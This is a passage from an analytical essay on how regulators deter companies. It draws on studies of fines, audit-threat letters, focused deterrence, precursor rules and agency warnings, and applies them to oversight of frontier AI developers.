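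The judge was also not persuaded that the law was too vague. He wrote that the phrase "high-level summary" was not very clear on its own, but that a precise list of topics followed it. xAI had asked whether the law covered systems that a developer licenses from someone else. The judge declined to answer because xAI had not shown that it had any such systems. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". A company can sue before anyone punishes it, but it still has to describe its own situation in some detail.

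The appeal court heard the case on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent decisions upholding other disclosure laws. But one judge asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remained in force.

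Nine days before the hearing, the same appeal court left in place companies' duty under California's climate disclosure laws to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but suspended their duty to report those of their suppliers and customers (The National Law Review, *Ninth Circuit Upholds California's Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements*). Training data seem closer to a company's own emissions, since a developer chooses the data for its own product. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports California in the case, compares the summaries to an ingredient label.

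xAI has published a summary, so it has complied at least formally with the law it is trying to overturn. But it cannot be sure that the summary will protect it. Popular AI describes the summary's categories as broad, and the state could still bring a case if it considered the summary inadequate.

xAI waited too long in a second case. Minnesota banned AI tools that make realistic nude images of real people, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation from 1 August 2026. The company sued on 27 July. Two days later it asked for an emergency order unless the state promised not to enforce the law, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge refused because xAI had let nearly three months pass since the governor signed the law. In September the court also refused a longer suspension, and xAI appealed.

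California turned down a similar request over a different law in December. Its lawyers told a judge that the state would not delay enforcing new limits on social media features for children while Meta, TikTok and Google challenged them (Atkins, 2026, *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits*). A delay might have made the litigation less urgent, but the companies would also have known that they could ignore the 1 January deadline.

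### Threats that officials may not make

A company that obeys every written rule may still have to worry about what an official privately wants from it. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group accused Maria Vullo of using her power over insurers as New York's chief financial regulator to cut it off from its business partners. It said she had told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would be less interested in their unrelated violations of insurance law if they stopped insuring gun groups.

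The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Vullo's conduct, if it happened as alleged, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and urge companies to avoid it, but they may not threaten companies with legal penalties to suppress the group's views. Vullo could still enforce insurance law against Lloyd's, but she had allegedly made leniency depend on something that law did not require.

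That is an extreme form of tangled demands. If the penalty for a late report depends on whether a developer has pleased the regulator in some other matter, filing on time does less to protect the developer. *Vullo* gives companies and their partners some defence against such bargains, but they need evidence of what an official said, perhaps in a private meeting. A company that depends on the regulator's goodwill may also prefer not to complain. The NRA brought the case, not Lloyd's. In July 2025 an appeal court held that Vullo herself was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

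## Do threats change the behaviour of actors who have not offended?

If an actor with a clean record judges p, q and r partly by what happens to others, it should behave better after seeing the authority punish someone else. It should also respond to a direct warning from the authority. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on polluters, taxpayers and people already known to the police.

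### Fines at neighbouring paper mills

Large American paper mills must report their water pollution every month, so regulators can learn of violations without an inspection. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 of these mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills recorded 423 violations of their limits on two common pollutants, but regulators imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000, so a mill that exceeded its limit could reasonably expect not to be fined.

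In the year after one further fine, the chance of a violation fell by about two-thirds across the state. To find out whose behaviour had changed, Shimshack and Ward used one variable for whether the regulator had recently fined any mill in the state and another for whether it had fined this particular mill. The first, which captures the regulator's reputation among all mills, accounted for a 64 per cent fall on its own. Adding the second raised the figure only to 67 per cent, a difference that could easily have been chance. So mills that had not been fined responded almost as strongly as the mill that had. The reputation effect shrank to about 27 per cent in the second year. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect.

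Regulators don't hand out fines at random, so something else might explain the fall. States with dirtier mills probably impose more fines, so Shimshack and Ward relied on changes over time within each state. They also allowed for the season, paper prices and the general decline in pollution. Regulators might also fine a mill after a bad spell that would have ended anyway, but bad spells lasted no more than about three months, while the average fine came more than five months after the violation. It is harder to rule out that a new state government fined one mill and also put pressure on the rest in ways that don't appear in the data.

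The mills might also have responded to fines by falsifying their pollution reports. Employees who do this can go to prison, and mills reported about the same pollution whether or not an inspector was there, which suggests the reports were accurate. But inspectors had to discuss each visit with the managers beforehand, so a mill could have cut its pollution for the visit and falsely reported similar levels the rest of the time.

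About half the mills in the earlier study broke a limit at least once during the period it covered. The follow-up, *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2007), gives more evidence about companies that were already obeying the law. It used records on 251 mills between 1990 and 2004. The average mill discharged less than 40 per cent of what its permit allowed. After a regulator fined another mill in the same state, average discharges still fell by about 6 per cent for one pollutant and 8 per cent for the other. Even the lowest discharges fell.

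Even a mill that normally discharges far less than its limit can exceed it by accident, because discharges vary with the weather and with the health of the bacteria that clean the wastewater. Mills that normally discharged less than half their limit accounted for about half of the violations for organic waste. A wider safety margin makes accidental violations less likely, so mills have more reason to widen it when a fine looks more likely. Mills with a higher risk of accidentally exceeding the organic-waste limit did cut their discharges more after another mill was fined. When Shimshack and Ward shuffled the record of fines at random among the mills, the effect almost disappeared, as would be expected if mills were reacting to fines in their own state and not to a national trend.

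### Why counting punishments misleads

In the follow-up study, the 13 states that fined at least one mill had two to four times as many violations per mill as the 15 states that fined none. This difference does not by itself show that fines cause pollution.

This is the selection problem. Punishments occur only where a threat has failed, so a threat that works leaves none to count. Suppose two agencies each supervise 100 factories:

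| | Feared agency | Timid agency |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in a year | 1 | 20 |
| Share of violations punished | all | half |
| Punishments in a year | 1 | 10 |

A timid agency can announce ten times as many punishments as a stricter one, even though it punishes a smaller share of violations, because it prevents far fewer of them. An agency that announces no punishments may have deterred everyone, but it may also have stopped looking for violations, or be enforcing a rule that nobody wants to break.

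The same problem affects comparisons between individual companies. Regulators tend to fine the worst mills, so in a simple analysis of the paper mills, one that had recently paid a fine looked more likely than others to violate again. The apparent increase in violations after a fine disappeared once Shimshack and Ward corrected for long-run differences between the mills.

Researchers can avoid the problem by observing how the same actors respond when the threat changes. The most reliable way is to change the threat at random, which tax authorities can do by varying the letters they send.

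### Letters that threaten an audit

In January 1995 Minnesota's tax department told 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers by letter that it would "closely examine" their next returns. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman 1996), the department's report, compared them with similar taxpayers who received no letter. On average, recipients with low and middle incomes reported $1,131 more income and paid $87 more in state tax, an increase of about 6 per cent. But the experiment had deliberately included many business owners. After Coleman adjusted for this, the increase in tax was only $41 and might have been due to chance. The balance still owing when people filed, which is a more precise measure, did rise clearly.

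The letter worked mainly on people who had something to hide and were able to hide it. *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 2001) found no clear effect on taxpayers who had no business or farm income and did not pay estimated tax. Most employees have little chance to evade because their employers report their wages to the government.

The Danish tax authority ran a larger experiment, which Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) describe in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* The authority audited half of a sample of more than 40,000 people. The next year it sent randomly chosen members of both halves a letter threatening an audit. The letters increased self-reported income but had no effect on income that employers and banks had already reported.

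Dina Pomeranz found a similar pattern among Chilean firms in *No Taxation without Information* (2015). Letters threatening closer monitoring had less effect on declared sales to other businesses, which leave a paper trail, than on declared sales to consumers, which often do not. In a second experiment, the tax authority told some small firms that it would audit them. Their suppliers, which had received no threat, also began paying more tax. An audit of a customer's purchases could expose sales that the suppliers had not declared.

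In all three countries, threats changed behaviour most where the authority had the least independent information. Where outside records already existed, most people were complying before the letter arrived. These results don't show that threats work best against hidden violations in general, because the authority said in each letter that it was about to check.

Most of these taxpayers may never have evaded tax, but nobody could tell in advance which of them had. An Austrian study mostly targeted suspected offenders. Austrian households with a television had to pay an annual broadcasting fee of more than €200, and the collection agency had found over 50,000 people who appeared not to be paying. For *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field*, Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler (2009) had letters sent to 95 per cent of them. Within 50 days, 7.7 per cent of recipients had started to pay, compared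 with 0.8 per cent of the others.

Some of that increase came from convenience, since the envelope contained a form and a prepaid reply. To isolate the threat, Fellner and colleagues varied the wording of the letters. When the letter included a paragraph stressing the risk of detection and the possible penalties, about one more person in every hundred paid than with the standard letter. Appeals to fairness did not help. The agency's inspections stayed the same, so the extra payments must have come from changed beliefs. A separate survey confirmed that the letters made people think detection was more likely. The threat had no effect on people who were not at risk of a penalty.

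A trial in Uruguay suggests that these beliefs may be cruder than the deterrence condition assumes. The tax authority wrote to more than 20,000 small and medium-sized firms and told some of them how likely an audit was. The letters increased tax payments, but firms told of a higher chance did not pay noticeably more than firms told of a lower one, so the reminder that audits exist apparently mattered more than the size of p.

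Armenak Antinyan and Zareh Asatryan reviewed more than 45 randomised trials in *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (2025). They estimate that a plain reminder raises the share of people who comply by 2.7 percentage points, from about a quarter. Adding information about enforcement raises it by another 3.2 points, compared with 1.4 points for an appeal to morality. They found signs that the effects are short-lived and that researchers are more likely to report statistically significant results, so the true averages may be lower.

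### When a threat of scrutiny backfires

Minnesotans with incomes over $100,000 responded differently from other recipients. Blumenthal and colleagues found that the tax they reported fell sharply after the letter, compared with similar people who had not received one. Coleman could not put a figure on the effect because high incomes varied so much from year to year. Some wealthy recipients seemed to respond by declaring more, but a test that gives less weight to extreme cases also pointed to a modest fall.

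Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, suggest that an audit is a negotiation for wealthy taxpayers with good accountants. On this view, they expect the auditor to question the return and eventually settle for a figure between the two sides' positions. If an audit is only possible, reporting a very low figure might attract attention. Once the department has promised an audit, that reason for restraint disappears, and they may as well start by reporting a lower figure.

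They proposed this explanation after seeing an unexpected result, and the high-income group was small. Still, a large company is often more like these taxpayers than like a household that has forgotten its television fee. It has specialist lawyers and many ambiguous items to dispute, and it may expect any investigation to end in a settlement. A promise to investigate may then change how the company presents its conduct without improving that conduct much.

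### Warnings in person

People may take a visit more seriously than a letter, and they may also talk about it. *Heard It through the Grapevine* (Boning et al., 2020) describes an experiment in which the US Internal Revenue Service sent officers to some firms that seemed likely to fall behind on payroll taxes and letters to others. The visited firms paid substantially more. Other clients of the visited firms' tax preparers also paid slightly more, although nobody had threatened them. Letters had a much smaller effect on the firms that received them and none on anyone else.

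Boston's Operation Ceasefire relied on face-to-face warnings. In 1996 police and prosecutors began calling gang members to meetings, where they warned that if anyone in a gang killed someone, the authorities would pursue the whole gang for every offence they could prove, down to minor drug dealing. Social workers and clergy offered help to those who wanted to leave their gang. This was concentrated enforcement, since the authorities reserved this response for gangs that killed.

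Anthony Braga and colleagues, who helped to design the programme, estimated in *Problem-Oriented Policing, Deterrence, and Youth Violence* (2001) that youth homicides in Boston fell by 63 per cent. Killings were also falling in many other American cities at the time. The researchers found Boston's drop unusually abrupt compared with other cities', but none of those cities was quite like Boston, and the programme covered the whole city at once, so no part of Boston could serve as a comparison.

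When Boston revived the programme in 2007, researchers could compare gangs that had received a warning with similar gangs that had not. In *The Spillover Effects of Focused Deterrence on Gang Violence* (2013), Braga, Robert Apel and Brandon Welsh studied gangs that had received no warning but were allies or rivals of gangs that had. Shootings involving these gangs fell by about 24 per cent relative to those involving other gangs. Like the paper mills, these gangs seem to have learned from what happened to others, though a gang may also shoot less because its rivals have stopped shooting.

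Braga, David Weisburd and Brandon Turchan reviewed 24 evaluations of such programmes in *Focused Deterrence Strategies and Crime Control* (2018). Most found less crime, but none of the programmes had been assigned at random, and studies with better comparison groups tended to find smaller effects. The meetings also offered help, so it is hard to say how much of any improvement came from the threat.

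HOPE, a probation programme in Hawaii, was tested in a randomised trial. A judge warned probationers that every failed drug test or missed appointment would mean a few days in jail, starting almost immediately. Under ordinary probation, they could often break the rules many times before anything happened, and then face years in prison. In deterrence terms, the programme raised p and q and reduced F. Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman reported in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (2009) that 21 per cent of HOPE probationers were arrested for a new crime within a year, compared with 47 per cent of a control group.

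The US Justice Department then funded a trial with about 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues found in *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (2016) that police later arrested about 40 per cent of the HOPE group and 44 per cent of those on ordinary probation, a difference that could be due to chance. The four sites had largely followed the original design, so poor execution is not an obvious explanation. Ordinary probation may have been stricter there than in Hawaii, which would have left less room for improvement, or the Hawaiian judge may have been unusually persuasive. Either way, an authority that adopts a threat that worked elsewhere cannot count on getting the same result.

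Nearly everyone in these programmes had a criminal record and had already seen what the police and courts could do to them, so the programmes are weaker evidence about actors who have never offended.

### A few large companies with hidden violations

The finding most likely to carry over to AI developers is that companies learn from one another's punishments. Paper mills noticed a $48,000 fine on another mill in the same state. A frontier AI developer would almost certainly notice a large fine on a direct competitor, because there are only a few such developers, they follow the same regulators, and their lawyers would study any fine closely.

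The size of the mills' response depended on violations being visible. The mills had to report their own pollution, so a fine on one of them mainly changed what the others believed about q, the chance that a detected violation is punished. Suppose a fine persuades companies that q is 30 per cent instead of 10 per cent, and that the penalty is $1bn. If p, the chance of detection, is 0.9, the expected penalty rises by $180m, which is more than the $100m that the developer in the earlier example would gain by skipping a test. If p is 0.05, it rises by only $10m. Fining one developer will therefore deter the others much less if they think their own violations would stay hidden.

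A letter that restates the law is unlikely to change a frontier developer's behaviour either. It can alert a household or a small shop that had hardly thought about enforcement, but a frontier developer already employs people to think about it. A letter that announces an inspection is more likely to have an effect, because it gives the developer new information about p.

Operation Ceasefire resembles AI regulation in that the authorities could name every group they wanted to deter and speak to each one directly. But a shooting leaves a victim, and the police often knew which gang was responsible. The same warning would do less to deter a developer whose violation might leave no visible trace.

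Competition between companies could also undo some of the benefit of punishing one of them. *Enforcement Spillovers* (Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack, 2017) studied several hundred large American factories under the Clean Water Act. A penalty on one factory reduced pollution at others under the same state regulator, including those in different industries. But pollution rose at factories in the same industry and region that answered to a different regulator. Evans and colleagues think this happens because the punished factory competes less effectively, so its rivals produce and pollute more. They roughly estimate that this increase could cancel as much as 70 per cent of the reduction at other factories within the state.

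A similar effect seems plausible among frontier developers, because they compete for many of the same customers and some answer to different governments. If one country's fine delays a developer's new model, a competitor abroad has more to gain by releasing its own quickly, so g rises for a company that the fine was not meant to affect. The 70 per cent figure for factories can't be used to estimate the size of this effect, because software crosses borders more easily than paper, but developers also depend on markets that several governments regulate at once.

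The selection problem is also worse with so few companies. If five developers each had a 10 per cent chance of committing a serious violation in any year, and regulators detected 30 per cent of violations, there would be a 47 per cent chance that regulators detected none over five years. If a threat cut each developer's annual chance to 5 per cent, that figure would rise to 69 per cent. Five years without a detected violation would therefore be only slight evidence that the threat had worked.

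Shimshack and Ward's study of over-compliance among paper mills tracked how far each mill stayed below its limit from month to month, which suggests a better measure than rare violations. A regulator could collect comparable figures from developers, such as how long they tested each model beyond the legal minimum, and check whether those margins widened after it punished somebody else. The figures would need some independent check, because a developer could look careful by reporting longer tests without running better ones.

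## When do regulators act before any harm is done?

A paper mill that discharges more than its permit allows has broken a precursor rule, even if the waste kills no fish. Lawmakers have other ways to act before harm is done, some of which apply much earlier.

### From attempted crimes to planned mergers

Under the English law of attempts, someone who intends a crime is guilty of attempting it only after doing something "more than merely preparatory". In *R v Geddes* (1996), a teacher had found a stranger in a school lavatory, and the stranger's rucksack contained a large knife, rope and masking tape. The Court of Appeal had little doubt about his intentions but overturned his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had not yet approached a pupil. Parliament has gone further for harms it fears more, and since 2006 British courts have been able to impose a life sentence for merely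 preparing for terrorism.

An endangerment offence does not require the offender to want the harm. London's Science Museum committed one by failing to control legionella, the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease, in its cooling towers. The museum argued that prosecutors had to show the bacteria had reached the public. The Court of Appeal held in 1993 that exposing people to a possible danger was enough.

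Judges can also forbid a particular person to do something that others fear he is about to do. English lawyers call this a *quia timet* injunction, Latin for "because he fears". Disobeying the order is contempt of court, so the order creates a new violation that is usually easy to prove. Judges want good evidence before they grant one. In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), a paper maker asked a court to stop a chemical company from piling up waste beside the river upstream, because a harmful liquid would eventually drain from the waste. The judge refused, since the damage was not imminent and the company might find a way to prevent it, but he left the paper maker free to try again if the danger grew.

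Licensing shifts the burden of proof. An American drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, so the regulator need not show that it is dangerous. The threat to withhold approval is easy to believe because refusing a licence doesn't close an existing business. That advantage disappears once a company is operating, as prosecutors' reluctance to put HSBC's licence at risk suggests. How well licensing protects the public also depends on how well officials understand the product. The FAA certified the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed.

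Merger control acts earliest, because officials have to judge a market that does not exist yet. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the authorities and wait, usually for 30 days. The authorities can then ask a court to stop the merger because it may substantially reduce competition, even though the companies have not yet raised prices. Merging before the waiting period ends is itself a violation, and three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6m for it in January 2025. Companies can also contest the paperwork. A federal court struck down an expanded notification form in February 2026, according to Mondaq's *FTC Updates* (2026).

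Blocking one merger seems to discourage others. *Settle for Now but Block for Tomorrow* (Seldeslachts, Clougherty and Barros, 2009) uses records from 28 competition authorities between 1992 and 2005. When an authority blocked 10 per cent more mergers, companies notified it of about 1.3 to 1.8 per cent fewer the next year. By the lower estimate, the rise in the two-year average of American blockings from 11 to 15 in 2003 cut the next year's notifications by 4.7 per cent. Seldeslachts and colleagues describe their estimates as upper bounds because of how they handled years in which an authority blocked no mergers.

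Negotiated settlements, in which the authority approves a merger on conditions such as the sale of a factory, had no such effect. Suppose two companies can propose a modest merger, which would certainly be approved and earn them $60m, or an ambitious one, which would earn them $100m if approved unchanged. The authority objects to half of all ambitious mergers. If it blocks those, the ambitious proposal is worth $50m on average, so the companies propose the modest one. If it instead trims them to modest ones, the ambitious proposal is worth $80m on average and never less than $60m, so the companies propose that one. Settling may still look sensible in each case, which is the commitment problem again. Settlements became much more common relative to blockings between 1995 and 2005.

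The researchers could only count the missing mergers, so it is harder to say whether those mergers would have done any harm. They cite a British survey suggesting that merger policy rarely deters beneficial deals. But the economist Espen Eckbo found no sign that Canadian mergers before 1985, when Canada did not enforce its merger law, were more harmful to competition than American ones. If he was right, there may have been few harmful mergers to deter. The evidence is also old, and *Unintended consequences of M&A* notes that American industries have become more concentrated since it was collected.

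### Why an earlier violation is easier to punish

In the game between the regulator and the developer, the regulator did not punish the violation because punishment could not undo the $500m accident. If it discovers the skipped test before the developer releases the model, however, it can delay the release until the developer runs the test, at a cost to the public of, say, $20m. The regulator loses $20m by acting and $500m by doing nothing, so it acts, and the developer can see that it will. Schelling calls this kind of threat a warning, because the regulator has an incentive to carry it out.

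The regulator also has less to prove before the release, when it only has to show that the developer ran no test. After an accident, it might have to show that the model caused the damage and that a proper test would have prevented it.

Because the earlier violation is easier to detect, the penalty can be smaller. If the regulator has a 90 per cent chance of noticing a missing test report and always punishes what it finds, a fine of just over $111m is enough to outweigh the developer's $100m gain. At a 5 per cent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $2bn. Officials are also more likely to impose the smaller fine. Delaying the release also removes much of the gain from skipping the test, so an even smaller fine might be enough.

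Precursor rules also have drawbacks. They apply even to developers whose models would have been harmless, and officials may feel petty punishing a company that has hurt nobody. If officials routinely let such violations pass, q falls and developers learn to ignore the rule. A developer can also run the required test and still release a dangerous model.

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares rules set in advance with lawsuits brought after harm occurs. Lawsuits do better when companies understand their own risks better than officials do, because each company can then choose its own precautions. They also tend to be cheaper, since courts act only when someone has been hurt. Rules do better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims would be unlikely to sue, perhaps because they could not tell who had injured them.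 The threat of a lawsuit is therefore enough to make most shopkeepers dry their floors, but a factory that might slowly poison a water supply needs rules.

A frontier developer fits neither description neatly, because it knows far more about its models than a regulator does but might cause more harm than it could pay for. Recent AI laws rely heavily on precursor rules. Shavell thought it often best to combine rules with liability. He argued that following the rules should not by itself free a company from liability, because the company would then have no reason to take precautions that the regulator had not thought of.

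### Warnings to companies accused of nothing

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising, but it has only limited power to make a company pay for a first offence. It can seek a fine if it had already condemned the practice in a contested case and the company knew that the practice was unlawful. As the FTC explains, it can send companies a "notice of penalty offenses" that lists such practices. A recipient that then uses one of them risks a fine for each violation.

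The FTC seldom used its power to issue notices of penalty offenses until April 2021, when the Supreme Court took away its usual means of recovering money for consumers. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC Issues Notice of Penalty Offenses to Over 700 Retailers*, two advocates of the power, Rohit Chopra and Samuel Levine, wanted to increase deterrence by "noticing whole industries". That October, the agency wrote to more than 700 companies about endorsements, but said it had not reviewed their advertising. It also wrote to more than 1,100 businesses that offer ways of making money, warning of fines of up to $43,792 per violation. The FTC added that being on the list did not suggest a company had done anything wrong.

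These notices mainly raise F, from little or nothing for a first offence to a potentially large sum, but do not make violations easier to detect. The disclaimer gives honest companies some assurance. The agency still has to follow through, however. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024), Lyft, a ride-hailing company, received its notice on 26 October 2021 but allegedly kept advertising hourly earnings that only its best-paid fifth of drivers achieved. In October 2024, the FTC announced that Lyft would pay $2.1m, which is very little for a company with annual revenue of more than $4bn.

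The commissioners had approved the notice 5–0, but they approved the Lyft settlement only 3–2. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, objected that the notice summarised cases from 1941 to 1980 about quite different products. She did not think a stock letter could give Lyft the "actual knowledge" the law requires, and she accused the majority of making a rule for the whole market without the usual procedure. The agency had lost a similar argument in *United States v. Hopkins Dodge* (1988), when an appeal court found that none of the decisions in an earlier kind of notice had condemned the practice at issue, according to Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer's *FTC Notice of Penalty Offense Letters* (2021). A company that compares its conduct with the old cases may therefore decide that its notice carries little risk.

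Andrew Ferguson, who also dissented in the Lyft case, later became chairman of the FTC, but the agency still sends warnings. On 29 October 2026 its staff wrote to 25 companies that sell health plans or find customers for sellers. The staff alleged no wrongdoing but mentioned fines of up to $53,088 per violation, according to National Law Review's *FTC Staff Send Warning Letters to 25 Healthcare Plan Marketers* (2026).

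In October 2019, Senators Brian Schatz and Sherrod Brown wrote to Visa, Mastercard and Stripe about Libra, a digital currency that Facebook planned to run with an association of other companies. The senators were not enforcing a particular rule, but they warned that if the three companies took part, they could expect close scrutiny "not only on Libra-related payment activities but on all payment activities", as Banking Dive reported. They also said that weaknesses in Facebook's risk controls could become weaknesses in the companies' own systems, according to BloombergQuint's *Senators Caution Mastercard, Visa, Stripe on Libra Membership*. All three companies left the project within days.

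The senators had chosen their targets well, since Visa had little to gain from Libra and a huge existing business to lose, so even a small chance of trouble outweighed the benefit. The letter may not have been decisive, because PayPal had left before the senators sent it and other members were already nervous. Facebook, which had far more to gain, carried on and tried again under the name Diem. Diem's chief executive said that federal regulators had praised the project's design but made clear that it "could not move ahead" (*Statement by Diem CEO Stuart Levey*). The association sold its assets for $182m in early 2022 (DW, *Facebook's crypto project sold amid regulatory pressure*).

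A threat to a company's other business, like the one alleged in *Vullo*, weakens assurance. The company may also receive conflicting demands. In March 2026, Ferguson warned Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and PayPal that refusing customers because of those customers' political or religious views might lead to an investigation.

In 2021 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase planned a product called Lend, which would pay customers 4 per cent interest for lending a digital currency tied to the dollar. Coinbase discussed the plan with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before launching it. In September the SEC's staff sent the company a Wells notice, a formal statement that they intend to recommend a lawsuit. Coinbase complained that the staff considered Lend a security but would not explain why, and it cancelled the product later that month.

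BlockFi, a competitor that had already launched a lending product, agreed in February 2022 to pay $100m to the SEC and state regulators. It went bankrupt that November, after several other crypto lenders had failed. The warning Coinbase received therefore spared it a likely penalty and may have spared its customers some losses, though Lend might have been safer than BlockFi's product. No court decided whether Lend was a security. Other companies learned what the SEC's staff would oppose but not where the legal line was, and that kind of vagueness raises r.

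### The dispute over agency threats

In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) defends the use of warnings in industries that are changing quickly, though many lawyers see them as a way for officials to avoid making proper rules. If an agency writes a binding rule early, its mistakes may stay in law for years. If it waits, companies may settle into harmful habits before anyone represents the public. A threat can influence companies in the meantime, and the agency can withdraw it if it proves mistaken. Wu thinks threats are much harder to justify in settled industries, where the agency knows enough to write a rule.

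One of Wu's examples is a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms". The next year the FCC investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. The company quickly agreed to stop and paid $15,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

In *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, Brito (2014) objects that Wu offers a false choice, because an agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops or use an emergency procedure to make a rule. Officials who know too little to write a good rule will also make bad threats, and Brito doubts they can be trusted to pursue the public interest. A company that disagrees with a threat may be unable to get a hearing. For example, courts have often refused to review warning letters from the Food and Drug Administration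 because the agency has not made a final decision.

Brito also describes the case of Buckyballs, small magnets that a New York company sold as a desk toy. Some children swallowed the magnets and suffered blocked intestines. The company added warnings and worked with the product safety agency on a recall, but in 2012, before any judge had ruled on the magnets, the agency asked shops to stop selling them. The company closed that year. Because the magnets did endanger children, the case supports a prompt hearing more than it supports leaving the product alone.

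In the Madison River case, the FCC's authority was doubtful, but its threat worked because the company was small and did not want to test that authority. Comcast, a much larger company, sued after the FCC ruled against it in 2008 for interfering with file sharing, and in 2010 an appeals court held that the agency lacked the authority to make that ruling. An agency can deter companies for years with a threat it could not lawfully carry out, but it mainly deters those that cannot afford a legal fight.

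Wu's argument also assumes that agencies represent the public reasonably well. The Technology Policy Institute's *Time for Broadcasters to Call the FCC's Bluff* argues that the FCC is no longer independent of the president and that broadcasters should challenge its threats in court without waiting for it to act. Informal threats are especially easy to abuse in this way because officials need not publish their reasons.

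Wu's reasoning applies better to Coinbase than to Lyft. Crypto lending was new, and nobody knew how it would develop, whereas the FTC has been condemning false promises of earnings since the 1940s. But the FTC's notices have a firmer legal basis than many informal threats, because Congress authorized the fines and a court can check whether the agency has proved its case. An agency that has to use threats in a new industry could adopt some of that discipline by publishing its reasons and setting a deadline to make a rule or drop the matter.

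### Industries that regulate themselves to avoid a law

A legislature can also threaten companies by proposing a new rule. In December 1993, US senators held hearings on violent video games and soon introduced a bill to create a government commission that would oversee ratings. The industry set up its own ratings board in 1994, and Congress never passed the bill.

In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled negotiations between a regulator and a polluter who both know that the legislature may impose a law if they fail to agree. Suppose a law would cost an industry $100m and prevent $300m of harm, and has a 40 per cent chance of passing. The industry expects to lose $40m if it refuses to negotiate, so it will accept voluntary measures costing up to that amount. The law's expected net benefit to society is $80m (40 per cent of $200m), so the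 regulator will accept any measures with a net benefit of at least $80m.

Voluntary measures can be more efficient because the industry chooses its own methods. If each dollar it spends prevents $4 of harm instead of $3, any package costing between about $27m and $40m suits both sides. Their bargaining power determines where in that range they settle:

| | Cost to industry | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
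|---|---|---|---|
| Law (average, at a 40% chance of passing) | $40m | $120m | $80m |
| Agreement, regulator bargains well | $40m | $160m | $120m |
| Agreement, industry bargains well | $27m | $107m | $80m |

The agreement can therefore prevent either more or less harm than the threatened law would on average. It also depends on how likely the law is. If the chance of a law fell to 10 per cent, the industry would spend at most $10m. The model treats the agreement as binding, but a real industry could stop keeping its promises once legislators had lost interest.

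There is some evidence that such threats work. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett used membership of conservation groups as a measure of how likely each American state was to pass stricter environmental laws. Companies cut toxic emissions faster in states with more members. This fits the theory but does not prove it, because the companies might also have been responding to local customers.

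Segerson and Miceli modelled a single polluter. In an industry with several companies, each would like the others to pay for preventing the law from being passed. A handful of companies can watch one another more easily than hundreds can, but one large company's refusal to join may be enough to lead to its passage.

### Is it wrong to punish before the act?

The philosopher Christopher New argued in *Time and Punishment* (1992) that punishing an offence before it happens need not be wrong. He imagined a motorist who the police know beyond reasonable doubt will speed, and whom they can fine only beforehand. If the motorist will deserve the fine, New saw no moral reason for the police to wait. We normally wait because we cannot be sure what people will do, which is an objection to punishing on weak evidence rather than to punishing early.

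Saul Smilansky replied in *The Time to Punish* (1994) that the motorist is still innocent when he pays. He can still decide not to speed, and respecting him as a person means leaving him that choice, however confident the police are about what he will do. Judges already rely on predictions when they refuse bail, which makes New's position more consistent than it first appears. But refusing bail is a preventive measure, not a judgment that the accused deserves to suffer.

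Punishment in advance also fails as a threat. If a motorist pays the fine whether or not he speeds, it gives him no reason to slow down. The police could promise to refund the money if he stayed within the limit, but the fine would then be a bond, and he could still choose whether to speed.

A precursor rule mostly avoids Smilansky's objection, because the offender has already chosen to do something forbidden. The objection applies more strongly the further the forbidden step is from the harm, since someone who buys a rope to commit a crime still has plenty of time to change their mind. In *Preventive Justice* (2014), the legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner accept that the state has a duty to protect people from harm but want strict limits on how it does so. In their view, the state should presume that people are harmless unless it has good evidence otherwise, and it should use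 the least restrictive measure that will work. Anyone it detains purely for prevention should have a court hearing, regular reviews and better conditions than a convicted prisoner.

Ashworth and Zedner were concerned mainly with the liberty of individuals, and a company whose product launch is delayed suffers nothing comparable to a loss of liberty. But a long suspension can destroy a small company, as prosecution destroyed Arthur Andersen. A regulator that halts a lawful activity because it expects harm should therefore have to show its evidence to a judge and return at fixed intervals to justify keeping the suspension in place.

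## Can a state credibly threaten a rival's project before it is finished?

A state that fears another state's weapons programme usually cannot take its evidence to a judge or withdraw a licence, as a regulator can when it wants to halt a lawful activity. The state can instead threaten sanctions, sabotage or an attack, often while the project is still lawful or while it only suspects that a project exists.

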